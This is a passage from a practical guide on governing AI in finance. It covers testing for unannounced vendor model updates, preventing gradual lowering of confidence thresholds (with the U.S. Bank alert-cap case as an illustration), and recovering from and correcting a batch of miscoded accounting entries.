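Vendors don't always announce changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults that Anthropic reported in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. The interface that customers' software used did not change. The paper recommends that customers write down what the model must do, test each type of risk separately, and block an update that fails any test. Separate tests would show a decline in reading discounts even if the update had improved the coding of telephone bills.

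Chishti and colleagues tried this with 25 programming prompts and found declines that an overall score could have hidden. Sonnet 4's program for one prompt passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but the evidence is weak because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request.

A company can allow for normal variation in a model's answers by running its saved test items every week and recording how many answers change. If three of 300 usually change and one week 25 do, the company should treat that as a model update, even if the vendor hasn't announced one. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, likewise compares versions on a fixed set of cases because live requests change over time.

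Frequent tests also limit how long a bad update stays in use. In one of COSO's illustrations, a vendor's update made its software worse at reading scanned contracts, and the legal team went back to the old version within 24 hours. But the team monitored the software quarterly, so the faulty version could have run for up to three months before anyone noticed.

### How threshold creep starts

Threshold creep often starts with a backlog. Suppose one of the wholesaler's reviewers leaves, and 620 entries are waiting for approval two days before the month-end close. If the manager lowers the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.94, 200 of them post immediately. Everyone can see the shorter queue, but the extra errors may go unnoticed for months. The manager therefore has good reason to think the change worked and to lower the threshold again at the next close.

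U.S. Bank faced similar pressure over software that flagged suspicious transactions. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, says that the bank capped the number of alerts so it could employ fewer investigators. Staff tested the caps by reviewing a sample of the alerts that fell just outside them. In the year to November 2011, on average, half of the transactions they reviewed led to a report of suspicious activity. The bank ended the tests in April 2012 but kept the caps.

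A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led the bank to file 1,528 late reports covering more than $318 million. Its parent company accepted the US Department of Justice's allegation that the bank had based the caps on staffing and resources. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

As the number of alerts grew, the bank's fixed caps left more of them unexamined, even though the bank didn't loosen the caps step by step. Its software wasn't AI that posts to a ledger, but a finance department can run a similar test by sampling the entries just above its confidence threshold, where errors are likely to be most common. A short-staffed department may be tempted to drop this test before other checks.

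The change log can show creep if it records the size of the queue and the evidence for each change. This invented log gives three warning signs:

| Date | Threshold | Entries waiting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 30 | 0.95 to 0.94 | 620 | Sample of 300 |
| June 29 | 0.94 to 0.93 | 840 | "See March test" |
| September 29 | 0.93 to 0.91 | 1,150 | None |

All three changes lowered the threshold just before a month-end, and the last two were made without a new test. Each change looks small compared with the previous setting, so the reviewer should compare the current threshold with the last one the company tested. Here the difference is 0.03, and nobody knows the error rate among the entries that passed only because the threshold was lowered.

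Besides threshold changes, the log should include changes to other settings that have the same effect. A manager can raise the amount limit, add suppliers to the approved list or switch off a duplicate check without changing the threshold. The company can still allow emergency changes if each one expires automatically after a few days.

### Recovering from a batch error

There appears to be no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 in which AI caused a batch error in accounting or payments. Such errors may still have happened, since companies rarely publicize them. Payment companies and banks reported several batch errors in 2026 that they didn't attribute to AI, and the recovery steps are much the same as for an error caused by AI.

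In the subscription example, software recorded 400 subscriptions as an asset, making 1,200 wrong entries worth $300,000 over three months. Suppose an accountant discovers the mistake in early October, after the books for July, August and September have closed.

#### Stop new commits

The company should first return the category to human approval and hold any payment or report that depends on the affected entries. It should also stop the model from learning from those entries, and save the logs before anyone changes a setting. It should act quickly because the error keeps growing. *A technical issue in Neonomics' service caused duplicate payment transactions* (2026), published by the Finnish postal company Posti, reports that a payment provider's fault affected some customers of Posti's invoice service between July 29 and August 6.

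#### Find every item with the same cause

The company can search its posting records for entries with the same prompt version and asset account, whichever supplier they came from. Sometimes a single file identifies the affected items. ITWeb's *FNB reverses duplicate card transactions* describes how a South African bank traced duplicate charges to a settlement file from another bank.

A search can miss wrong entries if the company has misunderstood what caused the errors. The wholesaler can check a random sample of 300 entries from outside the search results, but even if all of them are correct, the error rate could still be 1%. That would mean about 290 more wrong entries among the quarter's roughly 29,000 other transactions. The wholesaler should therefore also search in other ways, such as by supplier and by the words "subscription" and "license".

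#### Correct each item once

Employees may already have fixed a few entries. If they corrected 30, reversing all 1,200 would create 30 new mistakes. The company should correct the remaining 1,170, worth $292,500, and link each correction to the original entry.

A full reversal can also be wrong when part of the amount was correct. After a billing error by Nuvei overcharged Cash Practice's customers, Cash Practice (2026) explained that a customer who owed $600 but was charged $1,000 would get $400 back.

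Checking the corrections may take longer than making them. The Brussels Times' *BNP Paribas Fortis still working on fixing IT error* reports that the bank missed its own deadline for correcting about 40,000 duplicated transactions because it was running extra checks to avoid further mistakes. LHV's *Duplicate transactions incident resolved* (2026) reports that the Estonian bank restored customers' balances on the day it found its duplicates, but that a few exceptional cases remained the next day.

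The right to have a payment reversed may expire within days, so the company should request reversals of confirmed duplicates while it is still searching for others.

#### Assess closed periods

If the wholesaler corrects the subscriptions in October, its accounts for the calendar year will be right. But the third quarter's profit will still be $300,000 too high, and October's will be $300,000 too low. Both figures include the 30 entries that employees had already fixed in October. That is above the wholesaler's $200,000 materiality level, so the controller should discuss the error with the auditor and decide whether to reopen the quarter. Anyone who relied on the old figures, such as a lender, may need corrected ones.

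Errors can affect records that are much more than a quarter old. In January 2026, a fault at the French payments company Monext caused banks to reprocess card transactions from 2023, 2024 and 2025. It affected around 100 banks in 30 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Mystery bank debits leave Belgian customers in the red after system glitch*. A business customer that matched the repeated charges to old purchases could have altered records it had closed years earlier.

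#### Retest before restarting

The company should add some of the miscoded subscriptions to its saved test items, so that every later version has to get them right. It also needs to test a fresh sample of other transactions, because a prompt change that fixes subscriptions may cause the AI to record genuine assets as expenses. In COSO's example of an expense-monitoring model, people compare the retrained version with the old one side by side, and the control's owner and the reviewers sign before the new version goes live.

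COSO also recommends a log of each problem, its root cause, the correction and the results of later tests. The wholesaler should restart the category with approval of every item, then move to the $500 limit, even if the limit had reached $5,000 before the error. If the same cause appears in the log twice, the company should consider replacing that part of the model's work with a fixed rule.
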